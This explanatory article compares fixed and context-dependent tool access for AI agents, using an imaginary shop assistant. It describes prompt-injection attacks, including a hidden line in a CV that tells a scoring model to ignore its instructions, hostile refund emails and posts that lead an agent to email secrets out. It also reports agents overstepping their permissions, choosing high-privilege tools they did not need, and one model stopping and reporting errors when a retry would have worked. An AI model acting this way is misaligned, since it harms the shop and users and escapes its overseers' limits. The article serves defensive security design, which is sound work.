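# Fixed and context-dependent tool access for AI agents

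## How agents get tools and how access decisions are made

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model itself only produces text. To look up an order, send an email or pay out money, it calls tools, which are functions outside the model that read, change or send something. Developers usually choose an agent's tools once, when they configure it, and the agent keeps all of them regardless of who is asking or what the task is. Engineers call this a fixed tool set, or static provisioning. Under context-dependent access, the system instead decides for each request, task or call what the agent may do, based on facts such as who is asking, through which channel, for what task, and how much harm the operation could do.

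*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A growing share of them take actions as well as read data. The paper argues that agents make long-established principles for governing tools harder to apply, and it claims no new principles. The person who asks, the model that picks the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that carries out the call may be four different parties, and it is easy to mistake a check on one for a check on another.

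### An example: the shop assistant

Consider an imaginary online shop whose support assistant has six tools.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `search_help` | Searches the shop's public help pages |
| `read_order` | Returns the contents, delivery address and status of one order |
| `read_customer_record` | Returns a customer's contact details and history with the shop |
| `send_email` | Sends a message from the shop's support address |
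| `issue_refund` | Pays money back for an order |
| `run_sql` | Runs any command in SQL, the standard database language, on the shop's database |

A request source is a requester together with the channel through which the request arrived. The requester is the authenticated person or system whose message or event started the agent's current work. The assistant takes requests from four sources: the shop manager on the staff console, a support clerk on the same console, customers on the web chat, and a nightly scheduled job that a timer starts unattended.

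People also email the shop. When a task concerns an email, the shop's software copies it into the agent's context, because the assistant has no tool for fetching emails. The sender is a content source, meaning the origin of a piece of text or data in the agent's context. The sender is not a requester, even if the email makes demands. When a clerk asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the clerk is the requester.

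### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a customer types "Where is order 4127?" into the web chat. The message is handled by the model and the host, an ordinary program that carries all of the model's input and output. The host first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model will take into account. This includes the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of tools. Each tool on the list has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The schema for `read_order` specifies an order number.

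The model then writes a structured call, which contains the name `read_order` and the argument 4127 in a format that software can parse. The call is only text and has no effect on the shop until the host runs it. The host can also change it or discard it. To run the call, the host attaches a credential, the key or token that makes a service accept a call, and passes the call to the order system. In a sensible design, the credential never enters the model's context. The order system returns the order, the host adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the customer or writes another call. Long tasks repeat this loop many times.

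The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a host request a list of the tools a server offers and call them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, ed., 2012) describes how an application can obtain limited access to a service on someone's behalf. OAuth scopes are labels, such as `files.read`, that specify the limits of that access.

The two standards interact in the tool list. According to the *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026), a server may vary the list by caller, showing only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. This control is coarse, though, because a scope such as `email.send` carries no information about the recipient or the task, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

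Errors also go back to the model. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts pass on failures such as an invalid date so that the model can correct itself and retry. Likewise, when a refusal is returned as text, it stops one call, but the model may then look for another way to achieve the same result.

### Seeing a tool, holding a credential, having permission, being asked

Now the customer wants a refund. Whether the agent should issue it depends on several separate facts, which the phrase "the agent has access" doesn't distinguish.

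The model can see `issue_refund` because the host put it on the model's tool list. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes this list, which determines what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which determines what it is allowed to do. Hiding a tool makes a mistaken call less likely, but the agent may still be able to do the same thing with another tool. For example, an assistant that cannot see `read_customer_record` can still read the customer table through `run_sql` if the database account behind `run_sql` allows it.

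The host also holds a credential for the payment service, which accepts any properly formed call that carries the shop's key. The call doesn't show whether a manager, a customer or a timer started the assistant unless the host includes that information.

A permission is a rule in a policy that allows a given operation under given conditions. The shop might permit refunds when a clerk requests them but not when a customer does. If the credential works in both cases and no other component checks who made the request, the policy depends entirely on the model following it.

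An access decision can also depend on whether anyone asked for the action, which is separate from whether the action is permitted. A customer can sincerely ask for a refund that the shop's policy rules out. The reverse case is easier to overlook. A clerk who is entitled to issue refunds, but has asked only for a summary of the inbox, has not asked for a refund.

Product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a real example of this mix-up in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company dashboards. A tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the tester did want access, but the tester had no authority to grant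 it and so could not pass that authority on to the agent. Vuppala recommends giving the agent's connection a credential that can check access but not change it, so that the application refuses any attempt to change permissions, whatever prompted it.

### The basic concepts of access control

Computer security has had terms for these distinctions since the era of shared mainframes. Authentication is the verification of an identity, such as the clerk's, and authorization is the decision to permit or deny what the clerk wants to do. The *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, published in 2014 by the US standards agency NIST, warns against treating the two as the same thing. The dashboard case shows why, because the tester's sign-in was valid.

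Organisations commonly write authorization rules in one of two ways. Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches privileges to roles and assigns people to those roles, so everyone with the role "clerk" has the same privileges. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) grants or denies each request based on attributes of the requester and the resource, and on conditions such as the time of day. In an example from NIST, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A role is an attribute, so RBAC is in a sense a special case of ABAC. RBAC works well until decisions depend on several facts at once. Administrators then have to create a new role for every combination, a problem known as role explosion.

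Context-dependent access for agents is largely ABAC applied to tool calls. In the shop, a role rule could let clerks issue refunds, and an attribute rule could add that the order must belong to the customer whose case the clerk has open. Surapani and colleagues think roles alone are too coarse for a support assistant, but they also identify a weakness of attribute rules, which depend on attributes from a trustworthy source. If a rule depends on the purpose of a refund and the model itself supplies that purpose, the rule relies on information from the component it is supposed to restrain.

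Three further principles come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that engineers still cite.

Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. But "job" can be read broadly or narrowly. If the assistant's job is customer support in general, it may need all six tools. If its job is to tell one customer where order 4127 is, it needs `read_order` and perhaps `search_help`. Much of the disagreement over fixed and context-dependent access is about whether the narrower reading is worth the extra work.

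Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that designers need a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They were also wary of saving time by relying on a remembered check, since authority may have changed in the meantime. For an agent, this implies checking every tool call rather than checking only once when the conversation opens. The check also needs an enforcement point, a component outside the model that can stop a call before it takes effect. This component can be placed at several points in the system.

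Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The reason is that this makes mistakes easier to notice. When a rule grants too little, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody complains. If the system instead allowed access unless a rule blocked it, a faulty rule could let through something it was meant to block, and normal use might never reveal the error.

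### The confused deputy and prompt injection

A program can pass every access check and still do harm if it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

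The compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. Hardy found no faulty line of code. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. Users could then pass the compiler only references they already held.

The shop assistant is in the same position as the compiler. A customer using the web chat has no right to see another customer's order, but the assistant's database account can read every order in the shop. If the customer asks for someone else's order and the assistant shows it, the customer has used the shop's access rights instead of their own.

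Attackers can also use prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. David C wrote the article to correct the comparison many security engineers make between prompt injection and SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles a database command into a form field. Developers can prevent SQL injection outright with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the field as a command. A language model has no equivalent boundary between instructions and data, because it predicts the next piece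 of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

For that reason David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem. Surapani and colleagues accept that training lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorized actions, but they want the final decision made outside the model because training can't guarantee that such proposals stop. David C likewise emphasizes safeguards that limit what the system can do after an injection has worked.

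In the shop, a hostile email might contain a request to refund an order that arrived without any problem. A clerk then asks the assistant to summarize the inbox. `issue_refund` is in the model's tool list, the host holds the payment key, and the clerk is signed in and has permission to issue refunds. A rule that checks only the requester would therefore allow a refund call. To detect that the clerk never asked for a refund, the system has to consider the task or the email.

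### AgentDojo, a test for prompt injection

Researchers often measure defences against such attacks with *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a bank; a travel agency; and the chat service Slack. The original version has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

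In each case, the benchmark places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it and where the agent will come across it during the task. After the run, ordinary code checks what changed in the simulated accounts and mailboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too.

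The benchmark yields three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task correctly, without harmful side effects, despite the planted text. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. This rate can mislead on its own, since an agent that refuses everything scores zero. A low rate can also result from incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and one likely reason is that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection led them to attempt it.

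AgentDojo has stayed in use as models have changed. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of combinations at over 900, so scores from different years may not cover the same cases. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks and includes helpful third-party instructions, according to *StepGuard* (2026), which tests on both. An agent that ignored every third-party instruction would presumably do badly on AgentDyn.

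AgentDojo covers only part of the shop's problem. Its user tasks all come from a legitimate user, and the attacker reaches the agent only through the data it reads. A low attack success rate is therefore good evidence that the assistant resists hostile emails, but no evidence that it would refuse a web chat customer who asks for something only a clerk may have.

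## Why most agents have a fixed set of tools

Teams usually give an agent a fixed tool set because of how agent software works and how organisations have always granted access. Few choose it because they have judged it the safest option.

### Where fixed tool sets come from

In LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, the developer passes a list of tools to the function that creates the agent, and the list stays the same for every request. According to LangChain's *Agents* page, this is "the most common and straightforward approach". Varying the list takes extra code, such as a function that removes tools before each call to the model, for instance according to the user's role. One of LangChain's samples treats a user with no known role as a viewer, whose tools are all read-only.

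Changing the list can also cost money. Model providers keep a processed copy of the start of a prompt, which makes the next request with the same start cheaper and faster. Tool definitions come first in the prompt, so any change to them invalidates the whole copy, including the standing instructions and the conversation so far, according to *Tool use with prompt caching* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. To avoid this, Anthropic lets the model start with a few tools and load others as it needs them. A system can also keep the list fixed and refuse individual tool calls.

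An agent's credentials tend to be as static as its tools. A team that wants to prove an agent's value often connects it through an existing API key or service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person). In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a co-founder of the identity-management company JumpCloud says that the pilot then tends to go into production with the original token still active, and new tasks bring broader permissions. JumpCloud sells products for this problem, and the article doesn't measure how often it happens. As an example of the possible harm, the article describes how security researchers manipulated GitHub's agent workflows into fetching information from private repositories and posting it in public comments, which was possible because one agent had access to both.

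OAuth can give the agent a separate token for each user, but users normally consent before the agent has worked out what to do. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add details that scopes leave out, such as the amount and recipient of a transfer. But *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that the user must then consent to each call. It is easier to ask once for a scope that covers anything the agent might do. Scopes also don't define what the user is entitled to do, as *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains. For example, a refund scope in a clerk's token doesn't specify which refunds the shop lets clerks issue.

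Even a careful developer can't list everything a task will need, because some needs only become clear as the agent works. Suppose a customer asks where order 4127 is, and `read_order` shows that the parcel came back to the warehouse damaged. The useful next step may be a refund, which nobody mentioned at the start. A tool call can also give the agent access to something new, such as an account or shared folder. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, since existing methods mostly govern who may use actions that were already available.

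Many organisations set an agent's access by role, a method designed for human staff. An administrator sets an employee's access on the first day and changes it when the employee moves to another job or leaves. Nobody could reset it for every task, so a role had to cover everything the job might involve. This was tolerable because employees work at human speed and usually know which records they shouldn't open. Agents are given the same kind of roles but lack those safeguards. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives the example of an engineering agent whose role allows the same access whether it is summarizing a README file or debugging a live system. Software can change an agent's access between those two tasks almost instantly, so the practical reason for keeping access fixed is much weaker.

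Finally, developers grant extra access to avoid failures. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured refusing access by default because people notice wrongful refusals, but for the same reason developers may try to prevent refusals by granting more. It is also easy to grant too little. Noyan wrote an access policy for an imaginary company with six departments and had a language model generate 600 tasks for its staff. In 46 cases, a task needed a permission that the policy withheld from the staff member's department. Noyan revised the policy, which reduced the number to 3.

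### What agent frameworks check by default

A broad tool set would matter less if the framework checked each call before running it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that framework defaults lag behind the controls researchers have proposed, citing an audit of three frameworks.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit examined whether, after a model writes a tool call, the framework checks the argument values against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. All three frameworks control which tools an agent can use, but none of them checks argument values this way by default.

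LangChain and LlamaIndex look up a tool by the name the model wrote and run it with the model's arguments. A schema can confirm that an account number has the right format, but not that the money should go to that account. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of allowed actions and an API key with restricted scope, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplied.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the consequence with a simulated payment service. A fixed model output contained a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain executed it. When Mellafe Zuvic added a check that compared the account with an operator-approved list, the check blocked the same call.

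Mellafe Zuvic built that check and presents it as the remedy, but anyone can verify the main finding in the public code. The finding covers only the defaults in particular versions, not checks that Stripe may run on its own servers. Developers using the two general frameworks can also add a human approval step themselves. No framework could include the shop's refund rules, which only the shop knows. But a framework could refuse every call that changes something until the developer supplies a rule, and none of the three does.

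The risk from a missing check depends partly on the model. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic disguised the attacker's request as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, the kind suited to high-volume work such as customer support, attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average. The 15 flagship models averaged 19%, although a few of them also had high rates.

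### What surplus tools cost without an attacker

Extra tools can do harm even when everyone involved is honest. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose a high-privilege tool when an ordinary one would do. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, databases and government. Each offers three ordinary and three high-privilege tools.

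In one scenario, the user wants to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The ordinary tools make the change through the normal personnel process, with its validation and audit logs. The high-privilege tools include one that writes directly to the employee database and one that alters every company directory using master credentials. Each of the six tools can complete the task alone, so the agent doesn't need a high-privilege one. Yang and colleagues had two language models and human reviewers confirm that this was true of every scenario.

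The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call to the same tool succeeds. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying every ordinary tool.

Six of the eleven models tested did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The errors made it more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

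In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models. They also counted a case that the original measure leaves out, in which an agent tries each of the three ordinary tools once and then uses a high-privilege one. The high-privilege tool is still unnecessary in this case, because retrying any ordinary tool would have worked.

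| Model | Over-privileged runs, Yang and colleagues | Same measure, Parkinson and colleagues | Any use of a high-privilege tool, Parkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
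| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |

The two studies mostly agree on which models are more cautious. The large gap for Llama-3.1-8B may be due to differences in how the teams ran the model. In the later study, it often called nonexistent tools after an error.

Parkinson and colleagues also ran the scenarios with no tool errors on their three smaller models. Qwen3-8B then used a high-privilege tool in only 8.1% of scenarios, so most of its excess use of these tools was a reaction to errors. The shop's assistant would be doing the same if it switched to `run_sql` when `read_order` timed out. It would get the same order, but through a tool that can also delete every order in the database.

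Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged runs. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two models, and both refused far more harmful requests afterwards. But the rate of over-privileged runs fell only slightly for one model, from 68.8% to 62.5%, and rose for the other, from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Labels work somewhat better. When Parkinson and colleagues added a privilege rating to each tool's description, the over-privileged rate for Qwen3.5-397B halved, but the model mostly tried the other ordinary tools first and then used a high-privilege one anyway. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before escalating had more effect. With both the labels and the instruction, the model completed 51.1% of scenarios without any high-privilege tool, up from 18.8% with neither.

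Caution can also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the scenarios when it had no labels or special instruction. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

These tasks are simulated, and few real agents have three convenient substitutes for every tool. Both studies also used older models, and newer ones may behave better. Still, a model can ignore a label or an instruction, but it can't use a tool if the host doesn't hold the credential for it.

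### The case for a small fixed set

Permanently removing `run_sql` from the shop assistant would prevent that misuse at least as well as any conditional rule. Most fixed tool sets are too large, but a small one has advantages over context-dependent access.

A fixed set of tools is easy to audit because a reviewer can read the list of tools and credentials and know the most the agent could ever do. With context-dependent access, the reviewer also has to work out which conditions unlock which tools and who can cause those conditions. Switching six tools on and off independently gives 64 possible sets, and the shop would have to determine which can occur.

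A fixed set also prevents users from gaining access to more tools by impersonating someone, because the agent has the same tools for every user. If an assistant has only `search_help`, someone who successfully impersonates the shop manager gains no extra tools.

A fixed set of tools also doesn't need a classifier, whereas matching access to the task requires some component to decide what the task is. Noyan proposes a trained classifier that reads the user's request and predicts which permissions it requires, but accepts that an attacker who can influence the description of the task may obtain more permissions than the task needs. Noyan's main argument for changing access by task is that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, which is even more true if the agent is never given the credential for any task.

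These advantages depend on the tools' credentials being as narrow as the tool list suggests. `run_sql` is one entry in the list, but its database account may have access to everything the shop has stored.

### Separate agents for separate trust boundaries

If different people need different tools, the shop can build several agents, each with its own small fixed set. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI assistants through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, recommends a version of this for users who don't trust each other. Its central process, the gateway, passes incoming messages to one or more agents. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* recommends that each gateway serve one trust boundary, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, because everyone who can message an agent can direct it to use its tools. In OpenClaw's experience, most failures are cases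 where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for users who might attack each other, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. Giving each user a separate agent in the same gateway is not enough, because by default an agent running outside a sandbox can read the other agents' conversations and send them messages, though operators can restrict this.

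OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* page describes giving each organisation a complete copy of the gateway in its own container, with its own credentials, stored data and chat accounts. Higher-risk work calls for stronger isolation, such as virtual machines. The software that manages these copies is still experimental, and every organisation has to trust whoever runs the host machine. However, OpenClaw considers one shared agent acceptable for a company team if everyone is within the same trust boundary and the agent handles only business matters.

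The shop could have four agents. The web chat agent would have `search_help` and `read_order`. The clerks' agent would also have `read_customer_record`, `send_email` and `issue_refund`, and the manager's agent would have all of these plus `run_sql`. The nightly job's agent would have only the tools that job uses. Nothing a customer typed into the web chat could then get them a refund, because the web chat agent has no payment key.

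Fixed tool sets are enough when there are few groups, everyone in a group may do the same things, and each group can finish its work alone. The nightly job fits particularly well because its task doesn't vary. A public assistant that only searches help pages is also a good fit.

The web chat agent fails one of these conditions because its customers are strangers to each other. With a shared database account, `read_order` would let any customer see any other customer's order. Under OpenClaw's rule, each customer would need a separate agent. The shop could start a new copy of the agent for every conversation and give it a credential that covers only the signed-in customer's orders, but access would then depend on who is asking, which makes it context-dependent.

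The number of agents also grows quickly, as the number of roles does in role explosion. With four request sources and five kinds of task, the shop might need as many as twenty agents, each with its own credentials, instructions and logs.

Separate agents also make shared work harder. If a clerk takes over a case that the manager started, the clerk's agent has no record of what the manager's agent did unless the shop connects their histories. Connecting them opens a path across the boundary between the agents. The manager and the clerks also use the same staff console, so some component has to identify who wrote each message and send it to the right agent. A mistake in this step has the same effect as a mistake in an access rule. OpenClaw's separate copies can't yet share a chat account or a router for incoming messages because, according to OpenClaw, such features need explicit rules for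 identity and authorization.

Some tasks have to cross the boundary between agents. When a customer asks for a refund, the web chat agent could pass the request to the clerks' agent, which has the payment key. The clerks' agent would then be acting on a customer's words, relayed by another model, and could become a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents can bring their own memories and credentials, which create new opportunities for authority to drift. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system called SEAgent that has blocked this kind of escalation by enforcing access rules on how information flows between agents and tools. A simpler solution is for the web chat agent to open a ticket and for a clerk to decide, which works as long as the clerks can keep up.

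Dividing agents by user group also doesn't stop the hostile email that asks for a refund, because the clerks' agent both reads the inbox and holds the payment key. Adding a fifth agent that summarizes emails and has no tools, so it can't pay anyone, wouldn't remove the risk if a clerk wants the assistant to go through the morning's emails and refund every order that arrived broken. For that task, text written by strangers has to influence which refunds the shop pays, even if one agent reads the emails and another makes the payments.

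## Grading operations by the harm they could do

Some calls could do far more damage than others, and the shop's access rules have to reflect that however it divides its tools among agents. Operation risk is a grade for the harm a call could do, given its tool, its arguments and the data involved. This grade is separate from who may make the call. For example, the shop may allow a clerk to make a high-risk call but not allow a customer to make a low-risk one.

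### Five questions about each operation

Grading starts from the full list of tools and the credential each one uses. Someone who knows the business lists what each tool can do, then asks five questions about each operation.

| Question | Example of a less harmful answer | Example of a more harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does it read? | Public help pages | A customer's contact details |
| What does it change? | Nothing | The balance of the shop's bank account |
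| Whom does it reach? | The clerk who asked | An unknown email address |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, it saves a draft | No, it sends the message |
| How much can it affect at once? | One order | Every order in the database |

An operation's grade depends on more than one factor. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for assessing the risk of agents' actions, gives the example of permanently deleting cache files, which is irreversible but doesn't affect sensitive data. The framework also considers whether someone can restore the data and whether anyone can undo the consequences. The shop could restore a deleted order from a backup, but it couldn't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

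Some schemes give most weight to reversibility. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses it to arrange agents' actions into twelve classes. On that scale alone, even an unsupervised agent that only reads is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. The paper adds that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent considerably riskier, so read access needs its own assessment.

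Noyan separates read permissions from write permissions where the two could do different kinds of harm. Reading mainly risks data theft, whereas writing can let an attacker impersonate someone or leave something behind in the system. A grade is also useful only if it applies to something the host can grant or refuse. Noyan rejected a single permission for searching all internal systems because no one credential covers them all.

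The shop should have as many grades as it has ways of treating a call. Noyan has three tiers: refuse by default, grant with a justification, and allow by default. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) has five, from read-only tools to those that could cause large-scale harm. Five grades would give the shop more boundaries to argue about, with little benefit if it treated two of them the same way.

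### Why the arguments matter

A €20 refund and a €2,000 refund use the same tool and credential. If `issue_refund` had only one grade, the shop would have to either delay small refunds or allow large ones without review. The grade should therefore apply to the call, meaning the tool together with its arguments.

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades calls by the harm they could do, for an assistant that handles email, calendars and files. Adding a private calendar event is in the second-lowest of its four tiers, because the user can easily remove it. Rescheduling a meeting and notifying everyone invited is one tier higher. The tier of a delete call can depend on whether it includes a filter that limits what it deletes.

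Sometimes a call's arguments don't contain enough information to grade the harm it could do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the tools in AgentDojo's simulated office. A call that creates a calendar event lists the participants, so a program can check whether any of them are outsiders. A call that reschedules an event identifies the event but not its participants, so the program has to look them up. Similarly, a €30 refund on order 4127 looks modest, but the program has to look up whether the order cost only €12 or the shop has already refunded it.

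Tool names are a much weaker basis for grading. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of the interpretability of agents' tool use, used keywords to sort 968 tools into 920 low-risk, 27 medium-risk and 21 high-risk. This rough method put `python_exec` in the high tier and `run-code` in the medium tier, although both names suggest a tool that runs whatever program the model writes.

The host can't compute the final grade until the model has written the call, because the arguments don't exist before then. If the shop decides earlier which tools to show the model, it has to grade each tool by the most harmful call that the tool would accept.

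### Sorting 69 tools by hand

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) classified all 69 tools in AgentDojo's four simulated settings by hand, based on their descriptions, before running any experiments. Forty-four are local reads, which look up the user's own data, such as emails, files and bank details. Another 24 change something or send something out. The remaining tool, `get_webpage`, is the only external read.

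Fetching a web page can send data out as well as read it, because the address can contain data. An attacker could inject an instruction for the agent to add a customer's phone number to the end of an address on the attacker's site and fetch it. The attacker's server would receive the number as part of the request, whatever page it sent back.

Shavit's auditing system does not check local reads, because an injected read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. Exempting `get_webpage` as well made the system less secure.

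The shop can't copy this rule directly, because Shavit's classification is specific to AgentDojo, where the user owns the data the agent reads. In the shop's web chat, the agent passes what it reads to a customer. If it reads the wrong order, its reply discloses someone else's address without another tool call. Shavit also sorted whole tools, so the group of 24 doesn't distinguish between small and large payments.

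### General tools that contain other tools

Grades can also mislead if one tool can do the work of several others. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, asked a commercial coding agent to list every tool it had in one session and classify them by effect. The agent listed 143 tools with ten classes of effect. For each class, Takashita worked out whether the agent could still produce the effect if it lost every tool capable of it except the shell, which runs any command on the computer.

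Five of the ten classes remained reachable through the shell. The agent could still write files, start processes, reach the network, change the code repository and read secrets stored in its environment. The shell had been the only tool that could read secrets, so there was no other tool to remove for that class.

The other five classes were changing an external service, publishing something, contacting a person, starting another agent and scheduling a future action. The shell couldn't do these because it had no credentials for them. Removing the named tools therefore prevented an operation only where the shell also lacked the credential for it.

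This inventory covers one session, and the agent classified its own tools from their descriptions. It leaves out any permission checks that the agent's host applies to individual calls. But the basic point doesn't depend on the exact count, since a tool that runs arbitrary commands can do whatever its credentials allow.

The shop's equivalent is `run_sql`, which can replace both `read_order` and `read_customer_record`. It doesn't use the payment key, so it can't pay a refund unless another program automatically pays whatever refunds the database lists.

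Checking the arguments helps less with `run_sql`, because the argument is a small program. Even if the host accepts only commands that begin with `SELECT`, which normally just fetches data, one such command can copy the whole customer table, and in some databases it can also call functions that change data. The safest approach is to grade `run_sql` by the worst thing its database account can do. The shop could then lower the grade by restricting the account, or replace `run_sql` with narrower tools for the queries the manager needs.

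### Harmless operations that combine

Even careful grading of single calls misses harm that comes from several calls together. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an assistant for recent social media posts about a conference. An attacker has published a post with an instruction to read a configuration file on the user's computer and email it to an outside address. The assistant fetches the post with one tool, reads the file with another and emails it with a third, which gives the attacker the API keys in the file.

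Each tool works as its maker intended, and the attacker never has to break into the user's computer. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found that 8.7% of the tools and 27.2% of the servers could be useful in such an attack.

In *New prompt injection papers*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In a post on tool annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) conclude that the risk of a tool for searching emails depends on the other tools in the session.

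Tool calls can also cause harm in combination without an attacker. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously. Each booking fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight.

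Splitting the tools between agents doesn't necessarily prevent these combinations. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one by one can miss an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Parisel proposes a mathematical model for finding such connections but doesn't test it on real systems. The model treats any direct communication between two agents as two-way, because even a reply to a delegated task can contain injected text.

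Noyan would solve this by banning certain combinations of permissions. If a task appears to need both database access and external email, the system removes the email permission. The ban is easy to enforce but would stop a clerk's assistant from looking up an order and emailing the customer about it, which is a large part of its job.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a more flexible restriction on combinations. It concerns three properties that an agent may have:

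- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or an account.

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session. An agent that needs all three, and can't start a new session with an empty context, should not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

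Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that an attacker tries to use to steal a user's messages. Developers could remove property A by letting the assistant process only emails from trusted senders. They could remove B by running it in a test environment without private data. Or they could limit C by letting it send emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An agent's properties can also change during a session. It could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal systems.

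Willison welcomed the rule because the lethal trifecta covers only data theft, while property C also covers other damage. However, he objected to a diagram in which Meta labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even if it has no access to private data.

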